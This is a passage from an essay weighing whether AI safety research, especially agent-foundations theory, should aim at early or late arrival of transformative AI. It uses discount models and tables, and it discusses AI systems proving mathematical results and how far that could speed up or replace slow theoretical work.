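|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 2015 | 82% | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Close to Ord's | 55% | 12 | 2.5 |
| The baseline | 35% | 28 | 5.6 |
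| Kokotajlo's | 24% | 48 | 9.5 |

On the baseline, work for early worlds is 28 times as valuable in one model and 5.6 times as valuable in the other. These results are only illustrative, because Cotton-Barratt's periods differ from the baseline's. His early period ended in 2035, very close to the cut-off used here, but it had 20 years left when his colleagues answered and has about nine left now. His later period lasted 50 years, while the baseline's late worlds have no end date.

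The figure of 5.6 is the less trustworthy of the two because it assumes that three times as much past work had gone into later AI as into early AI. That was reasonable when much of the field was doing general theory, but most safety researchers now work on LLMs, so the ratio has probably reversed. If three times as much work has now gone into early AI, the growth model gives 1.86/3, or 0.62, which again puts late worlds ahead.

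Averaging resources correctly also gives late worlds more weight. Cotton-Barratt notes that the right quantity to average is 1/*r*, not *r*. Suppose early worlds get 1 unit of safety work, and late worlds are equally likely to get 2 units or 50. The average for late worlds is 26, which would suggest that extra work there does 1/26 as much good as in early worlds. But the average of 1/2 and 1/50 is 0.26, so extra work does about a quarter as much good, mostly in the late worlds where little other work happens.

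One answer in Kokotajlo's discussion *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* (2020) suggests that safety work may be neglected on very long timelines as well as short ones. By then there could have been an AI winter, and people might dismiss safety researchers as doomsayers. Ord also worries that people might dismiss them if predictions of imminent danger don't come true.

### A tenfold penalty for each decade

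Some estimates of the discount on late work are much steeper. Replying to a professor who thought somewhat longer timelines might be more tractable, one safety researcher put it at about tenfold for every decade of delay. The researcher argued that if the field kept growing at its current pace, a world with 20 years left might see almost 1,000 times as much total effort as a world with five. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, an hour of work would matter almost 1,000 times less in the 20-year world. The researcher's final estimate of tenfold per decade is less steep, combining a twentyfold penalty for crowding with a doubling in tractability that partly offsets it.

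These figures don't quite match, since 1,000-fold over 15 years is 100-fold per decade, not twentyfold. Twentyfold requires about 35% growth a year for as long as the penalty applies, and 100-fold requires 58%. A small field can grow that fast for a while, but seems unlikely to do so for 20 years. Another researcher, who agreed with the reasoning, guessed a penalty of three- to fivefold per decade and said tenfold didn't seem crazy.

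The main argument against the penalty is that research has increasing returns. If a problem needs a great deal of work before anyone has a real chance of solving it, a world with little time may be hopeless, and extra effort does more good in a world with more time. *AI x-risk reduction*, an essay on choosing academia over industry, takes roughly this view. Its author is quite pessimistic about success if AGI comes very soon, and thinks people have more leverage if it is at least a decade away.

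We can calculate how pessimistic someone must be for this to work. Suppose the difficulty of the problem follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. Extra work then has increasing returns only if the chance of success without it is below Φ(−*σ*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the standard deviation is a factor of ten, *σ* is 2.3 and the threshold is about 1%. If it is a factor of three, *σ* is 1.1 and the threshold is about 14%. So to expect increasing returns, someone has to be close to certain of failure or unusually sure how hard the problem is. Someone who gives humanity a one-in-three chance in early worlds should expect diminishing returns.

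Multiplier's *Timelines to what*, a 2026 blog post about career decisions, uses milder weights. It starts with when the most important decisions about AI will happen, which may be years after the AI arrives. Greenblatt endorsed a rough distribution for the timing of these decisions, with 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The post triples the weight of the first period and divides the weight of the last by three. After rescaling to a total of 100%, the four periods get 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

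The multipliers come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the post they could be totally wrong. The 40% includes worlds where AI arrives in 2031 and people make the big decisions in 2037, so it isn't the chance of a late world. Still, the weights imply that a unit of work before 2037 counts on average 4.5 times as much as a unit after it.

Multiplier adds that research aimed at late AI has two disadvantages. It is less neglected, and it relies on speculation about a situation that may look quite different from the present. Delaney makes the second point too in *What timelines to act on*, observing that it is easier to forecast how AGI will come about if it comes soon. This is Cotton-Barratt's nearsightedness, for which the median answer was only 1.5. Researchers who seek a general theory are trying to avoid this second disadvantage by not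 guessing at details. Cotton-Barratt suggested that researchers preparing for early AI should assume something about what kind of AI it will be, whereas with more time a more comprehensive approach might be preferable. But theorists can still choose the wrong questions, as the trouble with ideal agents that stand outside their environment showed.

### What is at stake in late worlds

The estimates so far compare how much a unit of work changes the chance of success. Forethought's note of January 2026 points out that success may also be worth more in some worlds than others. Its two authors considered worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. To estimate the value of the future in each world if AI doesn't take over, they multiplied four probabilities: that a tiny group doesn't seize power, that no other catastrophe happens, that enough people with good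 values have influence, and that society reflects well and different groups strike good bargains.

| Scenario | First author | Second author |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The authors disagree a lot about the absolute values, but both put 2035 highest. A slower approach gives institutions more time to prepare than in the 2027 scenario. The authors expect China to have more influence by 2045, and they think extreme concentration of power is more likely if China dominates. The first author's four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, so on those numbers the advantage of 2035 over 2045 is about 75% instead of the 93% in the note. The authors also say the ranking could have been different if they had done the exercise on another day.

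These differences are small compared with a tenfold penalty. They mean that someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world should prefer to work on the 2027 world only if they could reduce the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately probably meet that condition. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well within two years, so Forethought advises them to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. It advises people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, to look at least ten years ahead. Agent theory is mostly about preventing takeover, so this advice gives funders more reason than researchers to support it, but gives neither group much reason to plan for 2045 in particular.

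The note's remark that LLMs may be unusually safe complicates this. If learning from human text makes a system easier to align, some of the worst danger could be in late worlds with a new paradigm. Suppose the risk of takeover in late worlds is 10% if AI is still built from LLMs and 40% if it isn't. On the moderate estimate that 43% of late worlds have a new paradigm, those worlds contain 75% of the late risk. Theory would then be most applicable in the worlds where people most need help.

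People haven't always ranked the paradigms this way. An answer in the 2020 discussion describes "prosaic" AI methods (roughly, today's kind of machine learning) as hard to make safe, and contrasts them with more principled ones. If the successor to LLMs turns out to be more principled, late scenarios may be safer and there will be less need for theory. LeCun claims his own design has this advantage. But it seems unwise to assume that whichever method wins will have it, since companies will mostly choose on performance.

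Forethought and Kokotajlo also disagree about how fast late AI would take off. Forethought expects a slow takeoff, partly because the obstacles that delay AI would also slow its later progress. In 2020 Kokotajlo expected a fast one, because by then there would be more spare hardware and a greater chance that a new insight had set off the advance. He thought this would leave fewer warning shots, the small accidents that alert people to a larger danger, and so less chance to influence the outcome. The person he was arguing with considered himself much better at finding new paradigms than deep learning researchers were, so he expected to have most of his influence in these late scenarios. A discount on late scenarios that is right on average can therefore be wrong for a particular person, and it is most likely to be too steep for people such as theorists.

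### Ord's case for slow work

Ord accepts that work for early AI has special advantages but thinks the safety community may already be betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it. His essay for Forethought lists kinds of work that bring benefits only after several years, including foundational research, founding a field and completing a PhD. His example is a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He thinks there is a 1-in-5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for them.

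*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), which summarises an interview recorded in July, gives a wider range, suggesting that the risk of AI arriving first might reduce the value of a five-year project by a fifth to a half. This matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. Ord's examples of worthwhile long projects include alternatives to current alignment methods.

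Agent theory is a harder case than a book because it may need ten years or more. Work that pays off only from 2036 keeps 35% of its value on the baseline, about a quarter on Kokotajlo's forecast and somewhat more than half on Ord's own. To match a project that paid off at once, it would have to be 2.9 times as valuable before this discount on the baseline, four times on Kokotajlo's forecast and a little under two times on Ord's. These figures are well within the multipliers Ord has in mind.

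The multipliers are the weak part of the argument for theory because they come from growth. Ord helped to start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and after 17 years it has more than 10,000 members. He also cites AI governance, which one researcher was trying to found about ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. Agent foundations has had a similar length of time since MIRI's 2014 agenda and hasn't grown comparably. Its results may still be very valuable, but its supporters can't simply apply multipliers of 10 or 100 taken from projects that recruit people.

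Ord's advice about dividing up the work applies to theory more directly. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he draws a comparison with a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, because otherwise it will have wasted years of building time if the volcano stays quiet. Ord wants somebody to cover each plausible period, with individuals specialising in whatever they are well placed to do. He also thinks governments make the opposite mistake from his colleagues and give far too little attention to early AI.

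### How good theory has to be

The comparison between theory and work on today's models needs one more calculation. Let an hour of empirical work on today's models be worth 1 if current methods last and 0.4 after a change, the estimate reached above for a level 3 change. In the baseline's 1,000 worlds, current methods suffice in 560 early and 140 late worlds, and AI needs a new paradigm in 90 early and 210 late ones. The total value of the hour is

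560 + 140 + 0.4 × (90 + 210) = 820,

or 0.82 per world. An hour of theory that helps equally in every world must therefore be worth 0.82 to match it. Counting late worlds only, the empirical work is worth (140 + 0.4 × 210)/350, so theory needs to be worth just 0.64.

Theory that matures too slowly to help in early worlds must be worth more in each late world to match the empirical work. It can help in only 350 worlds, so it must be worth about 2.3 in each to match the empirical total of 820. If late worlds count for a tenth as much, the empirical total falls to 618.4, with 596 from early worlds and 22.4 from late ones. But the 350 late worlds then count as only 35, so theory must be worth about 18 in each.

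For any discount *d* on late worlds, the value that slow theory needs is roughly

0.64 + 1.7*d*.

The 0.64 matches what the empirical work contributes in late worlds, and the rest matches its contribution in early worlds, which theory has to make up for with later successes. The next table uses the estimates from earlier in this section.

| Discount on late worlds | Where it comes from | Value slow theory needs in late worlds |
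|---|---|---|
| None | All worlds count equally | 2.3 |
| 3-fold | Growth model, 2015 medians | 5.7 |
| 4.5-fold | Multiplier's weights | 8.3 |
| 10-fold | 4.6-fold per decade for 15 years | 18 |
| 15-fold | Direct model, 2015 medians | 26 |
| 32-fold | 10-fold per decade for 15 years | 54 |

The last row takes 2030 and 2045 as typical dates for early and late AI, as before. On that estimate, an hour of theory would have to do more than 50 times as much good in a late world as an hour of empirical work does when current methods last. The required multiple is lower when the chance of late arrival is closer to a half. Under the moderate inputs, about 44% of worlds are late, and the multiple for slow theory is 1.8 without a discount and 12 with a tenfold one.

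### When the link with timing matters

Premise 1 has little effect on some of these numbers. If all worlds count equally and theory is useful in all of them, only the overall chance of a paradigm change matters. The threshold of 0.82 is 1 − 0.6 × 0.3, where 0.3 is the chance that AI needs a new paradigm and 0.6 is the share of its value that empirical work loses if it does. Spreading the 300 new-paradigm worlds evenly between early and late dates would not change it. Counting paradigms that arrive without being needed, as in the earlier estimate with the halved Lindy figures, raises the chance of a change to about 43% and lowers the threshold to 0.74, again regardless of the dates.

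The connection between late AI and new paradigms starts to matter when people give early and late worlds different weights. For somebody who cares only about late worlds, the value of empirical work is 0.64 instead of 0.82, so theory looks better by comparison. For somebody who discounts late worlds tenfold, it is about 0.90, because empirical work loses less in the worlds this person mostly cares about, so theory looks slightly worse.

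The link between new paradigms and late timing also matters when theory is slow, but only if theory is more useful after a paradigm change than before one. If slow theory does the same amount of good in every late world, it needs to be worth 2.3 in each, with or without the link. If it helps only in late worlds with a new paradigm, the link matters. The baseline has 210 of these worlds, so theory must be worth 820/210, or 3.9, in each. If new paradigms were unrelated to timing, only 105 of the 300 new-paradigm worlds would be late, and theory would have to be worth 7.8 in each. Premise 1 therefore halves the value theory needs. This means the argument depends less on the durability of theorems than on the possibility that a planning-based successor would fit the theory better than LLMs do.

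Some researchers who favour preparing for early AI add that their work transfers fairly well to late worlds, while work for late worlds transfers less well to early ones. The calculation already allows for the first point, since the empirical work has some value in late worlds even after a tenfold discount. The second point is why slow theory has to be worth so much to justify choosing it. That threshold would fall quickly if part of the theory were useful by 2030. With a tenfold discount, theory that does a tenth as much good in early worlds as in late ones needs to be worth only 6.2, compared with 18 if it does no good in early worlds.

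### Why a small field can still deserve money

A bar of 18 is high, but one more hour of theory can clear it more easily when few people already work on theory. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of a field is worth the same amount, so going from 10 theorists to 20 does as much good as going from 100 to 200.

Suppose that 1,000 people do empirical safety work and 20 do agent theory, and that doubling the theory is worth only a twentieth as much as doubling the empirical work. These numbers are invented. One more person adds 1/1,000 to the empirical field and 1/20 to the theoretical one, so the ratio of their values is

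(1/20 × 1/20) / (1/1,000) = 2.5.

An extra theorist does 2.5 times as much good as an extra empirical researcher, even though the theoretical field as a whole matters far less than the empirical one. This ratio is slightly above the threshold of 2.3 for slow theory.

The same assumptions give a sensible size for each field. With 1,020 people in total, theory should grow until an extra theorist's advantage falls to the minimum theory needs.

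| Assumption about theory | Value needed | Number of theorists |
|---|---|---|
| Helps equally in all worlds | 0.82 | 59 |
| Helps only in late worlds | 2.3 | 21 |
| Helps only in late worlds, with a tenfold discount | 18 | 3 |

Steep discounts therefore reduce the amount of theory worth doing, though not to zero. A funder could accept the tenfold penalty and still pay for a few theorists. But diminishing returns can't justify moving a large part of the field into theory.

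The tenfold discount is probably also too large for theory, because it comes from crowding and theory may never become crowded. Cotton-Barratt counts only relevant resources. Suppose late worlds get ten times as much safety work as early ones, but 80% of it concerns LLMs and keeps 40% of its value after a paradigm change. Late worlds then get 10 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) = 5.2 times as much relevant work, so the discount for them falls by about half. If theory itself hardly grew, the right discount for it would be even smaller. But once a new paradigm appeared, thousands of researchers might move to it, and their work would be more relevant than anything people did in advance.

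A field can also be small because it isn't promising. The example depends heavily on the assumption that doubling agent theory is worth a twentieth as much as doubling empirical work. If it were worth only a two-hundredth as much, the twenty-first theorist would do a quarter as much good as another empirical researcher and fail every test in the table. The 2017 Open Philanthropy assessment gave this kind of theory low odds, which suggests that such values should be taken seriously, although its author still wanted to fund some of the work.

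The logarithmic rule may fail for very small fields as well. Three theorists in different cities, with nobody to check their proofs or train a successor, could achieve less than a tenth of what thirty would. The earlier result about increasing returns also implies that each additional theorist is worth more than the one before if the difficulty of the theory is uncertain by a factor of ten and its present chance of success is below about 1%. A funder who believed that would do better to build a proper research group or stay out of the field than to pay for two or three isolated people.

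## Whether the theory should be developed now, later or by AI

A funder could agree that a few more theorists are worth paying for but still decide to hire them in 2036, because if AI is going to be late, there seems to be plenty of time.

### The case for waiting

Cotton-Barratt objected in 2015 that preparation for early AI can only happen now, while preparation for late AI can wait until there are more people to do it. Those people may be able to see the new paradigm instead of guessing at it. Wrongly preparing for early AI is also easier to recover from than wrongly preparing for late AI, because it leaves time to change plans.

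The harm from waiting depends on how long the theory takes to develop. The next table gives the chance that a theory is ready before late AI arrives, assuming that the arrival is equally likely at any time from 2036 to 2056.

| Years the theory needs | Start in 2026 | Start in 2031 | Start in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 12 | 90% | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 0% |

A theory that takes five years to develop can wait until 2031 without losing any value. One that takes twelve years and starts in 2031 loses 25 of its 90 percentage points, or a bit more than a quarter of its value in late worlds. But its researchers could spend the five years before then working on early AI, which has a 65% chance on the baseline, and for many of them that would be worth the delay. Having more people later helps only if they also finish sooner, and a team that started in 2036 would have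 to finish in two years to match a twelve-year project that starts now.

### What can't be hurried

The usual reply is that theory needs serial time, meaning years of work in which each step depends on the one before. For example, nobody can work out the consequences of a definition before somebody has found it. Forethought makes the general point that something is lost if people put off all the work for long timelines. Training also takes time, and John Wentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, guesses that a brilliant young person needs three to five years of technical study before making important progress. One of his readers pointed out that the basic principles of aerodynamics were decades old when the Wright brothers began testing flyers, so by then it was far too late to influence the aeroplane through theory.

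*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example from agent theory, a line of work on what happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players are programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

In 1988 J. V. Howard showed that a program could safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz developed a general theory of such games. But a program that cooperates only with exact copies will defect against one that behaves identically and merely has a different layout. In 2014 Barász, Christiano and colleagues found a better program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about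 the other. They escape through a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers:

if PA proves "if *φ* is provable, then *φ*", then PA proves *φ*.

Let *φ* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of *φ* exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *φ* true. PA can verify this, so it proves "if *φ* is provable, then *φ*". By Löb's theorem, PA also proves *φ*, so both programs cooperate. If PA proves only true things about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

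This FairBot may search forever. Andrew Critch's 2016 version only checks proofs of up to *k* symbols, and two copies cooperate if *k* is large enough. Levine's list of open problems still included the question of how large *k* must be in September 2026.

The main result therefore came 26 years after Howard's program and 59 years after the theorem it relies on. The hard part was seeing that a theorem about provability could answer a question about cooperation. But 26 years overstates the serial time, because very few people worked on the question for most of that period. Logical induction took only two years from MIRI's 2014 agenda to the paper, though people had wondered about the problem before. Ten years seems a reasonable guess for a substantial piece of theory, which puts agent theory close to the middle row of the table.

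### Cheap proofs

AI may shorten those ten years. In September, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. The essay *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 372 open problems. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to the prime numbers. A late world would have at least nine more years of such labour, which is already cheap. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) cites a test in which AI systems solved seven of ten unpublished research problems to a referee's satisfaction, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

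Agent theory has some problems of this kind. For example, Levine asks a precise question about FairBot. Given a proof of *k* symbols that Löb's condition holds, how long can the shortest proof of the conclusion be? An AI can work on that today. Duclaux and colleagues have already formalised this kind of game theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their software writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

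Much of agent theory comes before that point. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* explains that the field is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Levine divides making an AI system into defining the desired behaviour, measuring it, training, testing and deployment. He thinks the first two stages need people such as mathematicians, philosophers and economists. For example, a tool for proving inequalities might correctly prove a weaker statement than the mathematician meant, and checking the proof would not reveal the mistake.

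### What mathematicians say they are losing

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how little people may understand a proof once they have it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean without a readable explanation. This troubled the Fields medallist Terence Tao, who said in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." He and 24 other Fields medallists had already argued in September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

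Agent theorists should take this complaint seriously, since many of them use proofs mainly to understand how agents behave. But it matters less if the aim is a guarantee. Suppose Lean verified a proof that every system of a certain design lets people switch it off. An engineer could rely on the result without following the proof, as long as the theorem correctly defined "lets people switch it off" and the real system met the assumptions. People would still have to understand the definitions, which are much harder to get right than the proof even though they are much shorter.

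Understanding can also come later, and a late world leaves years for it. The Riemann proof soon shrank to 300,000 lines, and in one version to 76,000. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Fields medallists are starting to understand it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, one of two respondents to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts (2026), expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces, as they already do with very long human proofs.

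Tao expects it to be slow, though. He describes five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. AI has sped up the first two most. He considers the last stage the slowest, the most valuable and the hardest for AI to improve. His stages also start from an open problem that somebody has already stated, and he says that building theories needs a separate analysis. For agent theory, stating the problem could easily take longer than any of the five stages.

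People often learn which results to state while struggling with a different problem. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He failed, but discovered on his own what happens when one repeatedly takes the differences between successive *n*th powers. He refused to sign because some mathematicians, himself included, care mainly about solving problems and see understanding as the means. Gowers also describes how his group in Cambridge tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and how LLMs then succeeded without any such insight. People who hope that a theory of agents will be necessary for making agents safe could similarly turn out to be wrong.

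### AI at work on agent theory

*What comes with cheap math?* (2026) describes the best example so far of AI doing agent theory. Its author and Anson Berns spent two months asking when one logical inductor can justifiably trust another. The inductors stand for people and for AI that improves over time, so the answer might help explain when people can safely rely on AI that is improving itself. They started with philosophers' results about when to defer to someone else's judgement, used Claude Opus 4.8 to translate these into the setting of logical induction, and checked the proofs with Lean.

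Claude could keep making progress where earlier models could not, but the author wasn't confident that AI had sped up the work. Several times, the Lean proof established something quite different from the claim in English. The author then spent weeks working through the results by hand to judge whether the mathematics was a decent model of reality, which Lean can't check. An impressive mathematical model is now much weaker evidence that its maker thought hard about the subject. The project also has known gaps, such as ignoring self-fulfilling prophecies, where a prediction changes the thing it predicts.

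*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) studies agents whose present and future selves play against each other. Its author also developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI, and in both projects people chose the subject.

AI working without human help has done better on problems where researchers can score the results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks measure. No benchmark measures whether a definition of "agent" is good. If this difference lasts, AI will take over empirical safety work sooner than theory, and human theorists will become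 relatively more useful.

We can put a rough number on the effect. If proofs take up a share *s* of a project's time and AI makes them *k* times faster, the project's length falls from *T* to

*T* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

With *T* = 12 years, *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 100, the project takes about six years. Starting in 2031 instead of 2026 then lowers the chance of finishing in time from 100% to 95%, whereas without AI it falls from 90% to 65%. So faster proofs strengthen the case for waiting even if AI never learns to choose a definition. If proofs account for only a tenth of the project's time without AI, which is possible in a field this unsettled, the project still takes almost eleven years with AI.

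AI may also learn to choose well. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* reports that Daniel Litt, a prominent sceptic who recently conceded a bet about AI's mathematical ability, expects AI to manage the remaining kinds of high-quality research in "not too much" time. AI's record over the past year favours his view, though *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that some mathematicians think AI will never be creative enough to invent new fields.

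If he is right, though, there may be fewer worlds where transformative AI arrives late. AI that chose research questions as well as the best scientists would speed up the rest of science and help find any new paradigm that was needed. A world still waiting for transformative AI in 2040 is therefore more likely than average to be one where AI remained much better at proving things than at deciding what to prove. In that world, people would still have to do the slow part of the theory themselves. The exception would be a world where AI had excellent mathematical judgement but something else, such as a ban or a shortage of chips, delayed transformative AI.

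### Unfinished theory as a guide for AI

In April 2025 Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that theory can be worth starting even if people have no hope of finishing it. Once AI can take over safety research, he reasoned, people will have to tell it what to work on, and they can direct it better in areas they already partly understand. Without unfinished agendas to hand over, they would have to depend more on the AI's own judgement. Nesov thought this mattered most for agent foundations and decision theory, because work on interpreting or controlling LLMs is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

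A researcher who posts as Charbel-Raphaël replied that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but that short timelines still cut the value of such work by perhaps a factor of ten. He added that it takes time away from policy and from work on existing systems. He also doubted that agent foundations was heading in the right direction. If its ideas are flawed, handing them to AI could entrench them, and it might be better to hand over less material of higher quality, perhaps about methods and verification. He also suspected some motivated reasoning, since the argument gives theorists a reason to continue their existing work.

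Even if the tenfold cut is right, theory keeps some value in early worlds. For someone who discounts late worlds tenfold, that value lowers the bar for slow theory by about two-thirds. Charbel-Raphaël's own estimate therefore makes theory look considerably better than it does under the assumption that it must finish before AI arrives.

If AI comes late, his point about lost hours is weaker, because there is time for both kinds of work. Nesov's argument also changes, because people could spend years giving AI rough questions, reading the answers and revising the questions, instead of handing everything over in one hurried step. They would need less theory in advance, but would make more use of what they had. The project on trust is a small example, since Claude had something to translate only because people had already developed logical induction and a theory of deference.

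Waiting could either reduce or increase the risk from flawed foundations. It gives people more chances to notice a mistake, but AI could also write thousands of correct theorems about the wrong definition, and their number might look like progress. Theorists can also get stuck without AI, as they did with ideal agents that are outside their environment.

Nesov's readers also disagreed about whether AI would ever take up these agendas. One thought the companies' leaders would have to respect a theory, since they would control the AI researchers, so theorists should work on their own credibility. Another replied that outsiders could use whatever models the companies sell. Others expected companies to keep their best models, or most of their computing power, for themselves. Events in 2026 support both sides. OpenAI used an unreleased model on Navier–Stokes, while the project on trust used publicly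 available ones. Access should matter less in a late world, where outsiders can wait a year or two for an equally good model.

### Wentworth's objection to the question

Wentworth thinks timelines should barely affect what alignment researchers work on. In 2022 he estimated that it would take at most 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best current idea for making AI safe. If AI is further away than that, he thinks researchers should improve their understanding and look for better ideas, whether they have 10 years or 100. Experiments may be the best way to understand something, so he didn't mean that they should all do theory. For training new people, he put the threshold at about five years.

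By Wentworth's own thresholds, timelines matter more now than they did then. Kokotajlo's forecast gives 28% to the presidential term that ends in January 2029, and about half to the next five years. But AI coding tools have probably shortened the 18 months, and Wentworth agreed that this would further shorten the period over which timelines matter. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research*, a 2022 reply, accepted most of his premises. It concluded that because AGI might be only five years away, mentoring and research that needs many years of sequential work were worth less than they seemed.

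Daniel Paleka raised a different objection, that timelines are closely correlated with whether the first dangerous AI will resemble current models. This is premise 1 in another form. He thought interpretability work on transformers might fail completely on other architectures. Wentworth agreed that the architecture matters greatly, but thought researchers should ask about it directly, because the architecture mostly determines the date rather than the reverse. Adam Jermyn answered that the date can also affect the architecture. If the world lost the ability to make chips, for example, researchers would have more years to discover a method that needs fewer of them.

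Jermyn is right that influence runs both ways, but Wentworth's advice is still good. Someone who estimates the chance of a new paradigm directly can decide how much to hedge against it without first settling when AI will arrive. Timing still matters for slow projects, which Wentworth passes over too quickly. Wentworth treats urgent work as deploying one best idea, but much of the empirical work on today's models also takes several years and would be too late if it started 18 months before the deadline.

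*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that nothing people can do soon would reduce the risk. It argues that they should then work on long projects even if they will probably run out of time. The author doesn't believe the assumption, and one reader objected that people had hardly tried most near-term approaches.

### What to start now

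These views recommend different theoretical work.

| View | Worth starting now | Better left until later |
|---|---|---|
| Theory can wait | Enough work to keep a few experts in the field | Most of the theory |
| Theory needs serial time | Training theorists and searching for definitions | Anything a large team could do quickly |
| Unfinished theory guides AI (Nesov) | Partial frameworks and clearly stated questions | Long proofs |
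| Flawed theory misleads AI (Charbel-Raphaël) | Methods for checking research that AI produces | Large frameworks on untested foundations |
| Timelines hardly matter (Wentworth) | Problems that many approaches to safety share | Work that helps only one approach |

Wentworth's example of a shared problem is abstraction, or how a system summarises a complicated world in simpler concepts. He came to it through agent foundations, but understanding it may also help people interpret neural networks. He doubts that work on defining agency is on the right path unless it helps with problems of this kind. Levine wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for researchers to measure the goals and beliefs of a real AI system. Under almost any of these views, such definitions would be a good place to start. They would give an AI researcher a clear target, and people could test them on today's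 agents before building much on them.

When an AI attempt at proving a stated conjecture costs a few hundred dollars, a theorist may as well try it now, and try again with next year's model if it fails. The main constraint is the theorist's time afterwards, so it makes sense to choose conjectures whose answers would change what somebody does next.

Training researchers is the hardest part to postpone. Tao proposes that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Few people could give such a talk on agent theory or tell when one is about the wrong thing. If a new paradigm appeared in 2038 and AI wrote a thousand papers on agents of the new kind, a student who began in 2027 could have ten years' experience of judging such work, while one who began in 2036 would still be learning the subject.
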